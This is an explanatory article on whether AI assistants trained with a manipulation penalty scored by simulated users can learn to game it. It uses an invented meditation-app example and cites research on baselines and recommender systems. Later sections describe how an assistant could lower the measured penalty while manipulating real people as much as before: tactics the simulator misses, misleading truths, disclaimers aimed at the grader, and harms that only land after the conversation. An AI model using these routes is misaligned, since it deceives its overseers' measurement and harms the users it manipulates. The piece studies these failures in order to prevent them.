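# Can an AI assistant learn to game a manipulation penalty computed from simulated users?

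## What is a simulated-user manipulation penalty, and why use one?

A simulated-user manipulation penalty is a method for training AI assistants not to manipulate people. During training, the assistant talks with a user simulator, a language model that plays a person. The developer subtracts points from the assistant's score whenever the simulated person seems to have been manipulated. The developer hopes that an assistant that doesn't seem to manipulate simulated users won't manipulate real ones either.

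Suppose a meditation app has a free version and a paid annual plan, and the company trains the app's assistant with a score that rises with subscriptions. When users ask whether the paid plan is worth the money, the assistant starts falsely telling them that the price goes up at midnight. The company then adds a penalty to the score. A simulated user states its beliefs about the plan before and after each conversation, and the assistant loses points for false beliefs. After this change, the assistant stops claiming that the price will go up.

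The assistant may now give straight advice, or it may have switched to another tactic that works on people but barely registers with the simulated user, such as a warm remark that people who are serious about their health tend to choose the annual plan. In both cases the *measured penalty*, the figure that comes from the simulator, has fallen. The company cares about *actual manipulation*, meaning how much the same replies would manipulate real people, and it cannot tell from the measured penalty which of the two has happened. The question is whether this kind of training makes assistants less manipulative, or only better at behaviour that the simulator misses.

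The app is invented, but researchers have staged a similar situation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked an assistant for everyday advice, and in some cases the assistant had a hidden incentive. One of the questions was whether mental health apps help people, and the hidden incentive there was commercial.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to adjust an assistant by score. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The model produces replies to a prompt, and each reply gets a number, the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. This changes the assistant's *policy*, its learned rule for choosing replies, which gives every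 possible reply a probability given the conversation so far.

The reward doesn't indicate why a reply succeeded. If a reply with a false deadline leads a user to buy a subscription, training makes everything in that reply more probable, including the false deadline.

The algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that the policy produces at least occasionally. Clay and colleagues showed this by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. A graded reward that gives credit for near misses could teach even behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. Manipulative language is unlikely to be that rare at the start. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation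 from AI Systems* that language models learn from internet text and novels that contain plenty of it, and that training on users' feedback can then strengthen it.

With a manipulation penalty, the score for a conversation becomes

total reward = *r* − λ*m*

where *r* is the reward for the task (here, 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise), *m* is the penalty, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The weight sets the price of manipulation in units of task reward. Suppose the false deadline closes 80% of sales and draws a penalty of 0.6, while plain advice closes 50% and draws none. With λ at 0.25 the false deadline still earns more on average, 0.65 against 0.5. With λ at 1 it earns 0.2, and training drives it out. A very high λ has its own cost, because if *m* also picks up some honest persuasion, the assistant does best by never recommending anything.

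Developers usually also subtract the KL divergence from the reward, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting version. Subtracting it keeps the language fluent and discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward to get high scores. It restrains every kind of change, so it can't replace a penalty on manipulation.

An early version of the weighted objective comes from recommender systems, the software that picks what people see in a feed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first trained a model of users on records of past choices. They then trained a recommender against that model, with extra terms in the objective that favoured items the users would also have valued under their original preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.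 Compared with a recommender without the extra terms, engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48, but engagement as judged by the users' original preferences rose from −1.24 to 5.61. The "real" users in this test were a hand-built simulation, so the result shows that the objective can work when the user model is roughly right, but it shows little about real people. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same structure to conversation, with a reward for the task, a penalty for deception, and a language model that supplies the listener's beliefs.

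### Manipulation and persuasion

A penalty on all influence would be useless, because a good adviser changes people's minds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation influences a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Telling a user "The paid plan adds a sleep course, and you said you sleep badly" is persuasion, if it is true. The midnight deadline is manipulation even if the user would have been happy with the plan.

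On this view, manipulation always does *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It does *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. In practice, the first can occur without the second. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, they told the model to pursue a covert goal using manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal but did not tell it to use such tactics, and told it not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies in the first condition contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% in the second. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people's beliefs or actions. A penalty that counts manipulative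 phrases could therefore teach an assistant different behaviour from a penalty that tracks changes in the user.

Philosophers and AI researchers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation*, Carroll and colleagues sort the proposals by four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An *incentive* exists when influencing the person raises the system's reward in training, as it does in the meditation app. But a system may never act on an incentive, and a system with random parameters could manipulate somebody by chance. *Intent*, as they use the word, means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. There is no agreed test for intent, but a definition that drops it also includes accidents, such as a manipulative reply that the policy tries once during training and never repeats.

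*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of an attempt to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because influence that a person notices is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear what the person must be unaware of. For example, a subscriber may know that a sales assistant wants a sale but not that training selected its phrasing for that purpose. *Harm* is the most political of the four because it requires a baseline, an account of how the person would have fared otherwise, and people disagree about which baselines are neutral.

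In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues deliberately define manipulation broadly. They call a system's communication manipulative if it gets a person to respond in a way that benefits the system by bypassing their rational deliberation, putting them in a faulty mental state, or threatening them. The definition requires neither intent nor harm to the person. An advantage is that "benefit" is easy to establish for a system in training, because the developer can look up its objective. The definition also covers graphic warnings about smoking and films with a plot twist, which Kenton and colleagues accept as a drawback.

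A penalty must give every conversation a number, so its designers have to choose a definition while these disputes are unresolved. Even the definition in Akbulut and colleagues brings intent back in with the word "deliberately", but they measure manipulation with a language model that checks for eight kinds of cue and does not assess intent.

### The simulated user

Each turn of a conversation depends on what the user says, so training an assistant through reinforcement learning requires something to reply to it. A user simulator writes those replies. The simplest kind is a *role-playing simulator*, a general language model instructed to act as a user with a certain goal and personality. A *fine-tuned simulator* is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. For example, in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator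 when a judge model finds its reply hard to distinguish from something the real user could have written.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish a simulator's job of writing the user's side of the conversation from its job of evaluating the assistant. A single model can do both at once. A prompt template in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) has a model, as the user, answer the assistant's latest message and grade it −1, 0 or 1. Developers can also divide the work between models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), one model rates replies from the user's point of view, while another predicts whether the user will end the conversation or, in one setting, act on the assistant's advice.

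For a manipulation penalty, the simulator's second job is to report the user's state, such as what the user now believes about the annual plan, how strongly they want it, and whether they would buy it. Shen and colleagues studied this task on its own. They recorded how much people agreed with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation, then asked language models to predict the change. A simulator may write convincing user messages and still misjudge how a reply would change a person's beliefs, and the penalty depends on that judgement.

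### The case for simulation

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is that reinforcement learning needs a great many trial conversations, and each one with a real user takes up that person's time. Abdulhai and colleagues trained one fairly small model for one task on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues, which is close to the number of people Akbulut and colleagues recruited for all nine of their experiments.

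Training with simulated users can also carry over to real ones. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask useful questions before it generates an image, using simulated users who knew exactly which image they wanted. They then tested it with 76 people over 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, people matched their reference images better and answered fewer questions than with the untrained one. This is good evidence for simulation when the assistant's reward matches what the user wants. In the meditation app, the reward for a sale can conflict with the user's interest, and an assistant that learned to exploit a weakness in the simulated user would earn more reward.

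The ethical reason for using simulated users is at least as strong. A policy must try a manipulative reply before a penalty can make that reply less likely, so training on real users would expose them to manipulation. In their work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues cite expense and the risk of side effects as reasons to train on simulated interactions. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they invented the investment funds and food supplements that their model promoted. Such precautions suit a short study that ends with a debriefing, but they would be hard to maintain over thousands of rounds of training.

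People also often fail to notice when they are being manipulated. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search page or a chat assistant, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the researchers told the assistant to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of those using a search page that listed them near the top. Only 22.3% of people in these persuasive chats reported any bias. When the researchers also told the assistant to hide its purpose, 40.7% still picked a sponsored book and 14.6% noticed something. A penalty based on user complaints would have missed most of these cases.

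Asking people directly is not much better. They can be wrong about what a system did, and *Characterizing Manipulation* notes that asking whether it changed someone's behaviour can prompt a yes. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that a penalty based on human ratings works only if the rater has not been manipulated, and suggested using a separate person who took no part in the conversation. With a simulated user, a developer can ask about beliefs after every message, delete the question, and replay the conversation with a different reply to compare the effects.

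This last argument is weaker than the other two. Researchers can measure changes in real people's beliefs without asking whether they felt manipulated, as Akbulut and colleagues did with ratings before and after. And a simulator trained on people's writing is learning from people who mostly failed to notice manipulation.

The opposing worry, which Kenton and colleagues raised in 2021, is that simulated people have quirks that real people lack. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too generous in their feedback. If a quirk creates a *blind spot*, a kind of influence that works on real people but barely raises the measured penalty, training can push the assistant toward that influence. The penalty will then fall while actual manipulation stays the same or grows.

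## How is the penalty calculated?

The penalty *m* is a distance between two states of the user. One is the user's state after the conversation. The other, the *baseline*, stands for how the user would be if nobody had manipulated them. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[*r*] − λ · E[*D*(*u*, *b*)]

As before, *r* is the task reward and λ is the developer's weight on the penalty. *u* is the user's state after the conversation, written as a short list of numbers, such as how likely the user thinks a price rise is and how much they want the annual plan. *b* is the baseline, the same list for the comparison state. *D* measures how far apart the two lists are, for instance by averaging the absolute differences between their entries. E averages over the conversations the policy might have, since users and wording vary.

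Penalties of this form predate language-model assistants. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted agents in small grid worlds to reach a goal without needless damage, such as breaking a vase. At every step, they reduced the agent's reward by a weight times the distance between the state of the world and a baseline state. They treated the baseline and the distance measure as separate design choices, and traced different kinds of bad behaviour to each. For a manipulation penalty, the baseline is the harder choice because it determines which changes in a person count against the assistant.

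### Four baselines

Six invented conversations in the meditation app show how the candidate baselines differ. Each row follows one belief or wish, scored from 0 to 100, and the last four columns give its final distance from each baseline.

| What the assistant does | Before → after | Initial state | Without the assistant | Informed user | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, correctly, that the plan renews automatically | 20 → 90 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
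| Claims, falsely, that the price goes up at midnight | 10 → 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Talks a user out of checking the refund terms, which they misremember | 80 → 80 | 0 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Sets a bedtime reminder for a user who wrongly thinks the plan covers the whole family | 80 → 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Mentions the sleep course to a user who sleeps badly (wish to buy) | 40 → 65 | 25 | 25 | 0 | none |
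| Tells a user who sleeps well that serious people buy the annual plan (wish to buy) | 40 → 65 | 25 | 25 | 25 | none |

The user's *initial state* is the easiest baseline to obtain, because it takes only one question before the conversation. But with this baseline, the honest correction about renewal and the false deadline get the same penalty, 70 points. Any penalty on belief change itself has this defect, and an assistant trained with one would learn to leave people's mistakes uncorrected. Abdulhai and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier measure of deception, which records how much a listener's beliefs move but not whether they move towards the truth. People also change without being manipulated, as Carroll and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation*, and many of these changes are good for them.

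Using the initial state as the baseline also permits manipulation that keeps a belief in place. In the refund conversation, the user would have read the terms and discovered the mistake, but the assistant prevents this, so the belief stays at 80 and the penalty is zero. Krakovna and colleagues produced a simple version of this behaviour in a grid world where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent only has to walk to a goal, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. With an initial-state baseline, it takes the dish off the belt anyway, because the world cannot return to its initial state once someone has eaten the sushi.

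The equivalent for preferences is "lock-in". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a therapy chatbot. If training fixes the chatbot's goal to what a user approves of at the start, and that user approves of some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot is rewarded for encouraging them, even if the user would later have questioned them.

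Comparing the user with how they would have been *without the assistant* handles the refund conversation, because the user would have dropped to 10 and the assistant is penalised for the other 70 points. But the honest correction still gets a penalty of 70 if the user would never have found out about automatic renewal on their own. A maths tutor would get the lowest penalty under this baseline if its pupils learned nothing from it. The baseline also doesn't penalise falsehoods that the user would have picked up elsewhere, such as a common myth about meditation.

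Someone must also decide what counts as the absence of the assistant. For a recommender system, *Characterizing Manipulation* lists a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's product and no platform at all. For the meditation app, the user might think alone for five minutes or read the company's pricing page, which may make them keener to buy. The choice can also be political if people would have become more polarised without the system.

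Krakovna and colleagues found another problem with this kind of baseline, which they call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent avoids the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Similarly, an assistant could earn credit for a correct explanation early in a conversation, then restore the user's mistake before the final question about beliefs. The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. In a conversation, the developer would leave out one message at a time and replay the conversation from that point. Some messages take effect only later, so the developer has to continue both versions for several turns, which multiplies the amount of simulation.

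A more demanding baseline is *the same user when informed and reflective*, someone with the same tastes and circumstances who knows the relevant facts, has time to think, and recognises the tactics in use. This baseline reflects the idea that manipulation exploits limits in human reasoning. A false deadline works because the user is in a hurry and can't easily check it. The informed user would ignore it, so the distance between the two is large. A good reason has the same effect on both. The sleep course raises the wish to buy to 65 in both, so the distance is zero. Flattery also moves the actual user by 25 points, but the informed user stays at 40. Unlike the other baselines, this one separates the two conversations, and so measures the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation.

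The informed-user baseline also avoids a problem with defining manipulation as hidden influence. That definition fits cognitive biases well, but guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss and still count as manipulation in ordinary speech, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. The baseline tests whether the pressure would move someone who had thought it through, regardless of whether the actual user noticed it. The designer then has to decide what a reflective person gives weight to. For example, *The Ethics of Manipulation* suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously wrong.

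This baseline also gives some wrong penalties. It penalizes the assistant 80 points for the user's error about family accounts, which was unrelated to the request for a bedtime reminder. The designer could subtract the distance from before the conversation, so that only new errors count, but this would also cancel the penalty in the refund conversation. The baseline also doesn't penalize manipulation towards a conclusion the person would have reached anyway. If the assistant flatters the user who sleeps badly and raises their wish to buy to 65, the distance is zero, even though the assistant gave them no reason to buy.

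Nobody can observe the informed user, either. Carroll and colleagues describe an "omniscient" user in their recommender study, who can access and absorb all content, but they set the idea aside as impractical because no such person can supply data. The 2024 paper adds that treating one version of a person as the authority is a moral choice, which the developer has to make and defend.

*The truth* is easier to look up, at least in an invented scenario, and Abdulhai and colleagues use it as the baseline in their measure of deception. It handles the renewal correction and the false deadline correctly. Like the informed user, though, it penalises the assistant for mistaken beliefs the user already held. It also penalises honest uncertainty. If a price rise has a 70% chance of happening and the assistant says so, the user ends up 30 points from the truth if the price rises and 70 if it doesn't.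 A larger problem is that many things an assistant can influence, such as how much someone wants the annual plan, are neither true nor false. Even for factual beliefs, the developer has to list the right facts in advance. *Characterizing Manipulation* gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. This creates a false belief about the risk of flying, which a checklist of crash reports would miss.

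In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the incentive to influence people instead of penalizing the distance. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. Their method calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. In the meditation app, a sale would earn a reward only if the user would have bought with the beliefs and wishes they would have had under that default. The false deadline then earns no reward, but neither does the sleep course. The assistant may still change people's minds as a side effect, so the method relies on unintended influence being mostly harmless.

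Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, several of which correspond to the baselines above. Each objective either left the system with an incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the best policy. One of their own proposals permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would prefer the outcome to having no system. If a system could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, the person's two possible selves would disagree about what it should show them, so the proposal permits only inaction.

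### Running the calculation with a language model

Suppose the developer picks the without-assistant baseline and wants to know how a conversation affects a user's wish to buy the plan. The developer first writes a persona for the simulator's prompt, which the assistant never sees. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a persuasive model on simulated people with hidden profiles of this kind. Each profile describes why the person resists, what motivates them and how far they trust the other side. It also includes rules of behaviour, for example that an approach stops working if it is repeated more than twice without progress. The persona also needs a starting belief. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) spread starting beliefs across low,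 medium and high ranges, with some random variation within each. It also made some simulated people more responsive to logic and others to emotion or authority.

The developer then measures the user's state. Moore and colleagues ask real and simulated people how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before the conversation, after each of the persuader's messages, and at the end. In training, the question must stay out of the conversation, or the assistant could react to it. Liu and colleagues therefore copy the conversation so far, ask the question in the copy, and then delete the copy. They ask a yes-or-no question instead of requesting a number, and use the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The difference between the two is a score between −1 and 1. Unlike a written answer, this score doesn't depend on a random draw.

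Suppose the simulated user's wish to buy starts at 40. After a conversation in which the assistant uses the false deadline, the same question gives 72. For the baseline, the developer goes back to the start, shows the same persona the pricing page with no assistant present, and gets 45. The distance between the two results is 27 points. Researchers can't do this with one real person because they can't return that person to their state before the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore had to compare people who talked with the model against other people who read fixed information cards.

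Changing the baseline changes only the comparison run. If the baseline is the user's initial state, the developer reuses the 40. If it is the informed user, the developer gives the persona the true facts, names the tactics the assistant used, and tells the model to think it over before answering. If it is the truth, the developer looks up the answer and needs no second run.

One run isn't enough, because both models choose their words partly at random. Suppose four runs give 72, 66, 78 and 64 with the assistant and 45, 41, 47 and 43 without it. The distances are 27, 25, 31 and 21, which average 26. The penalty is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so with λ at 1 the assistant's reward for a sale is 0.74 instead of 1.

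Averaging only after computing each user's distance keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. If flattery raises the wish to buy from 50 to 70 in half of the users and annoys the other half, who drop to 30, the average wish to buy stays at 50, but the average distance is 20. But random variation in the answers also counts as distance, so even a harmless conversation draws a small penalty.

A developer can also penalize the assistant after each message, which gives training more information about which message caused the harm. Liu and colleagues compute a similar score after every turn, based on the change in belief since the previous turn. Over a whole conversation, these changes add up to the final belief minus the first one, which is equivalent to using the initial state as the baseline. They used the score as a reward because they wanted the model to persuade. Simulated people in new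 scenarios fully accepted its proposals in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained only on outcomes. Belief readings from a language model are therefore informative enough to guide training, at least when the people being persuaded are also simulated by language models.

A penalty would use the same readings with the sign reversed, but reversing the sign alone would reward the assistant for putting people off the plan. The designer has to penalise either the size of the change, whatever its direction, or only changes that favour the company. If the designer penalises the size of the change after every message, a belief that rises by 30 points and then falls by 30 adds 60 points to the penalty, although the user ends up where they began.

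That may be what the designer wants. In the human conversations that Moore and colleagues recorded, about half the people barely changed their views, while the rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly reverted. A single question at the end would therefore understate the influence on someone who bought the plan halfway through.

Every number in such a calculation depends on the simulator's answers, and language models predict how people's beliefs change only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 in the study by Shen and colleagues.

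### The recommender experiment

In a 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues carried out the whole procedure with a simpler kind of user model. At each step, the recommender shows a *slate*, a mix of content, and the user picks an item. Preferences and items are both directions on a circle, and items closer to the user's preference produce more engagement.

A real recommender has records of slates and choices but can't observe preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to infer them, using 7,500 records of ten steps each. The network estimated a user's current preference from their history, and a fixed formula, the *choice model*, turned this estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusted the network until the predicted choices fitted the actual ones. In the formula, an item's chance of being chosen rises with its share of the slate and exponentially with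 the engagement it offers. The trained network could then simulate a user by repeatedly estimating a preference, drawing a choice and adding that choice to the history.

For the baseline, they defined *safe shifts*, changes in preference that they trusted not to be especially harmful. They did not try to list every harmless change, so the penalty also applies to some of those. The two safe shifts they used were no change from the initial preferences and the "natural" change that a user would undergo with a random recommender, which they used to approximate having no recommender.

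The distance *D* compares two valuations of the same items. It is the engagement that the chosen items produce under the user's actual preferences, minus what they would produce under the safe ones. If a recommender has taught somebody to love content that their earlier self would have ignored, *D* is large. The objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Because engagement itself appears inside each distance, the expression simplifies:

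*e*(current) − ν₁*D*₁ − ν₂*D*₂ = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)·*e*(current) + ν₁·*e*(initial) + ν₂·*e*(natural)

Each *e* is the engagement from the same items, valued by the current, initial or natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three terms equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. They also scored each policy by the plain sum of the three terms.

The preferences of the hand-built "true" users drifted towards whatever would make the feed they expected more engaging. In two regions of the circle, these users chose more predictably, which made engagement easier to get. With a random recommender, most users drifted to one of these regions. The unpenalised recommender drove them to the other, where engagement was higher.

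| Trained on | Penalty | Score with the true users | Score according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True users | no | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| True users | yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | no | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised policy trained in simulation scored 15.52 with the true users. That was close to the 16.05 scored by the penalised policy trained on those users, and far above the 3.36 scored by the unpenalised policy trained in simulation.

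The learned model was good enough to train on, but it scored the unpenalised policy at 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. Nearly all of the error came from one of the three terms, engagement under the users' natural preferences, meaning what they would have wanted without the recommender. The model estimated this term at 1.48, when it was really −1.83. Its estimate of current engagement was 6.49, close to the true 6.40, so a developer who checked the model only against observed engagement would have missed the error.

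The penalised policy trained on the learned model scored slightly higher than the one trained on the true users when scored with the learned model, but slightly lower when scored with the true users. The differences are about half a point or less and could be due to chance variation between training runs, but they are in the direction we would expect if training had fitted the policy to the learned model's errors.

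The recommender had little opportunity to find such errors. At each step it chose among six kinds of slate, each centred on a different part of the circle. The researchers gave the learned model the same formula for making choices that the true users followed. When they deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong formula, its estimates of preferences remained close to the best possible ones, though larger errors made them worse. Half of the training records came from a recommender that showed the random slate 80% of the time, so the training data included plenty of behaviour close to the model's own baseline.

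A language model's user simulator has none of these advantages. No known formula connects a sentence to the belief it produces in a person, and real conversations won't cover most of what an assistant could write. Carroll and colleagues expected real users to be harder to model, because people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. An assistant can also try a new phrase in every reply until it finds one that sways people but has little effect in the user model, which the recommender couldn't do with only six slates to choose from.

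## How could an assistant lower the penalty without manipulating people less?

Write *m̂* for the measured penalty on a reply, *m* for the actual manipulation and *e* for the simulator's error. Then

*m̂* = *m* + *e*

A negative error means that the simulator understates the manipulation, and a positive error means that it overstates it. Putting this into the training reward gives

*r* − λ*m̂* = (*r* − λ*m*) − λ*e*

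The part in brackets is what the developer wants, task reward minus actual manipulation. The last term raises the assistant's reward when the error is negative and lowers it when the error is positive. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it reinforces a reply whose manipulation the simulator fails to detect just as it would reinforce an honest one. The weight λ multiplies both the actual manipulation and the error, so a heavier penalty also increases the reward for negative errors.

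The penalty is a distance and can't go below zero, so *e* can't go below −*m*. An error can therefore at most cancel the penalty on a manipulative reply, not turn it into a reward.

### Selection is enough

This can happen without the assistant intending any deception. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the best-looking of several options should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be the one with the most favorable error. In their illustration, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

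Robotics researchers had the same problem when they trained controllers in simulated physics. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls it simulation optimization bias. The paper shows that the best score found on a sample of simulators is, on average, at least as high as the best score truly achievable, even when the errors in the simulators' settings are unbiased. The bias arose without the controllers detecting that they were in a simulation.

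Recommender systems may be an everyday example. In *Characterizing Manipulation*, Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that feeds spread clickbait and angry posts partly because the algorithms learned that these raise engagement. Platforms then had to use explicit rules to demote this content.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a test for gaming in which a language model was given 441 pairs of plans and asked to guess which plan in each pair a simulator would score higher. It couldn't do so reliably, which the paper treats as evidence that the model's gains did not come simply from gaming the simulator. The test would catch a model that can recognize what the simulator scores highly. But reinforcement can make a reply more probable without enabling the model to identify why it scored well, so a failure to predict the scores is weak evidence that no gaming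 occurred.

### Three ways to sell a subscription

Suppose the assistant in the meditation app has three styles of reply. In style A, it explains plainly what the paid plan adds. In style B, it openly pressures the user with the midnight deadline. In style C, it subtly misleads the user with the remark about people who are serious about their health. The task reward measures sales relative to style A, and λ is 1. The numbers are invented.

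| Style | Task reward | Actual manipulation | Measured penalty | Total with actual manipulation | Total with measured penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, openly pressuring | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C, subtly misleading | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The simulator's figures are accurate for A and B but 0.5 too low for C. With these figures C wins easily, but A would win if the penalty tracked real people.

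Suppose the policy starts by using A in 60% of conversations, B in 30% and C in 10%. Many training algorithms reinforce a reply according to how far it scores above the average. With the measured penalty, the average is 0.91, so C is 0.39 above it, A is 0.01 below and B is 0.11 below. Training therefore discourages even plain advice from the first step. If the formula used actual manipulation instead, the average would be 0.86 and only A would be above it.

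If training continues until the policy uses only C, the measured penalty falls from 0.32 to 0.20 and task reward rises from 1.23 to 1.50. Both of the developer's figures improve, but actual manipulation rises from 0.37 to 0.70.

The simulator didn't change during training. At the start it understated manipulation by only 0.05 on average, because C was rare, and its scores for individual replies correlated at 0.89 with the actual values. A developer who validated it on the starting policy's conversations would have been satisfied. By the end the average understatement was 0.50, because training had moved the assistant to the one style the simulator gets wrong.

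The penalty helped a little compared with training on sales alone. Without it, the assistant would have settled on B, which manipulates people slightly more than C. But the trained assistant is still much worse than the one the developer started with. If C's actual manipulation were 0.9 instead of 0.7, with the same measured penalty, training with the penalty would leave people worse off than training without it.

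The obvious response is to raise λ. For A to beat C, the extra penalty on C has to outweigh its extra sales:

1.0 − 0.1λ > 1.5 − 0.2λ, so λ > 5

With an accurate simulator, A would have beaten both others at any λ above about 0.86. Raising λ works here only because the simulator still penalises C a little more than A. If it gave C the same 0.1 as A, the λ terms would cancel and C would beat A by 0.5 at every λ. If it gave C less than A, a higher λ would widen C's lead.

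### Four routes to a low reading

An assistant can lower the penalty most directly by using a tactic that the simulator doesn't register, as in style C. A language model playing a tired parent isn't tired and won't pay for the subscription, so pressure that works through fatigue, or through wanting to belong, may leave little trace in its answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found that the simulators missed some behaviours and invented others. If a kind of flattery leads real people to buy but doesn't affect simulated users, it adds little to the penalty.

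An assistant can also use misleading truths, like the reports of real plane crashes, in this way. For example, "Nearly all our long-standing members are on the annual plan" may be accurate simply because monthly subscribers leave sooner.

The assistant could also change what the simulator reports without reducing the pressure on a real person. For example, it might mention the midnight deadline and then add that the decision is entirely the user's and that nothing it has said should sway them. A person would take this disclaimer as a courtesy and still worry about the deadline, but a language model asked afterwards whether the user's view has changed may treat it as a reason to answer no.

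Language models that grade answers have weaknesses of this kind. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested models that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct one. One accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%, though neither string would persuade a person of anything. The task differs from reporting a user's beliefs, but both scores depend on how a model reacts to text the policy wrote.

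An agreeable simulator makes this easier. If the assistant says "So you're clear on the refund terms", the simulated user may agree, and its answer to the belief question that follows may then show no misunderstanding. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes prompted simulators that accept flawed document edits that a person would send back. Training with such a simulator lowered an assistant's editing score from 32.2 to 26.1, although the same kind of training improved its maths.

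The assistant can also cause harm that happens only after the conversation ends. For example, telling a user "Start the free trial, you can always decide afterwards" doesn't change what they believe about the price, but it earns money because some people forget to cancel. If the developer questions the simulated user when the conversation ends, the measurement won't include the renewal charge a month later.

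Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* how much the timing of feedback can matter. They trained shopping assistants on the preferences of a simulated customer, who judged the service either immediately or after learning how the purchase turned out. The assistant trained on immediate judgments learned to make false claims, for example that a television had a resolution it lacked. The researchers also tested both assistants on 200 people, who shopped for items with a required feature and could return them later.

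| Simulated customer judged | People's rating at once (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| After seeing the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

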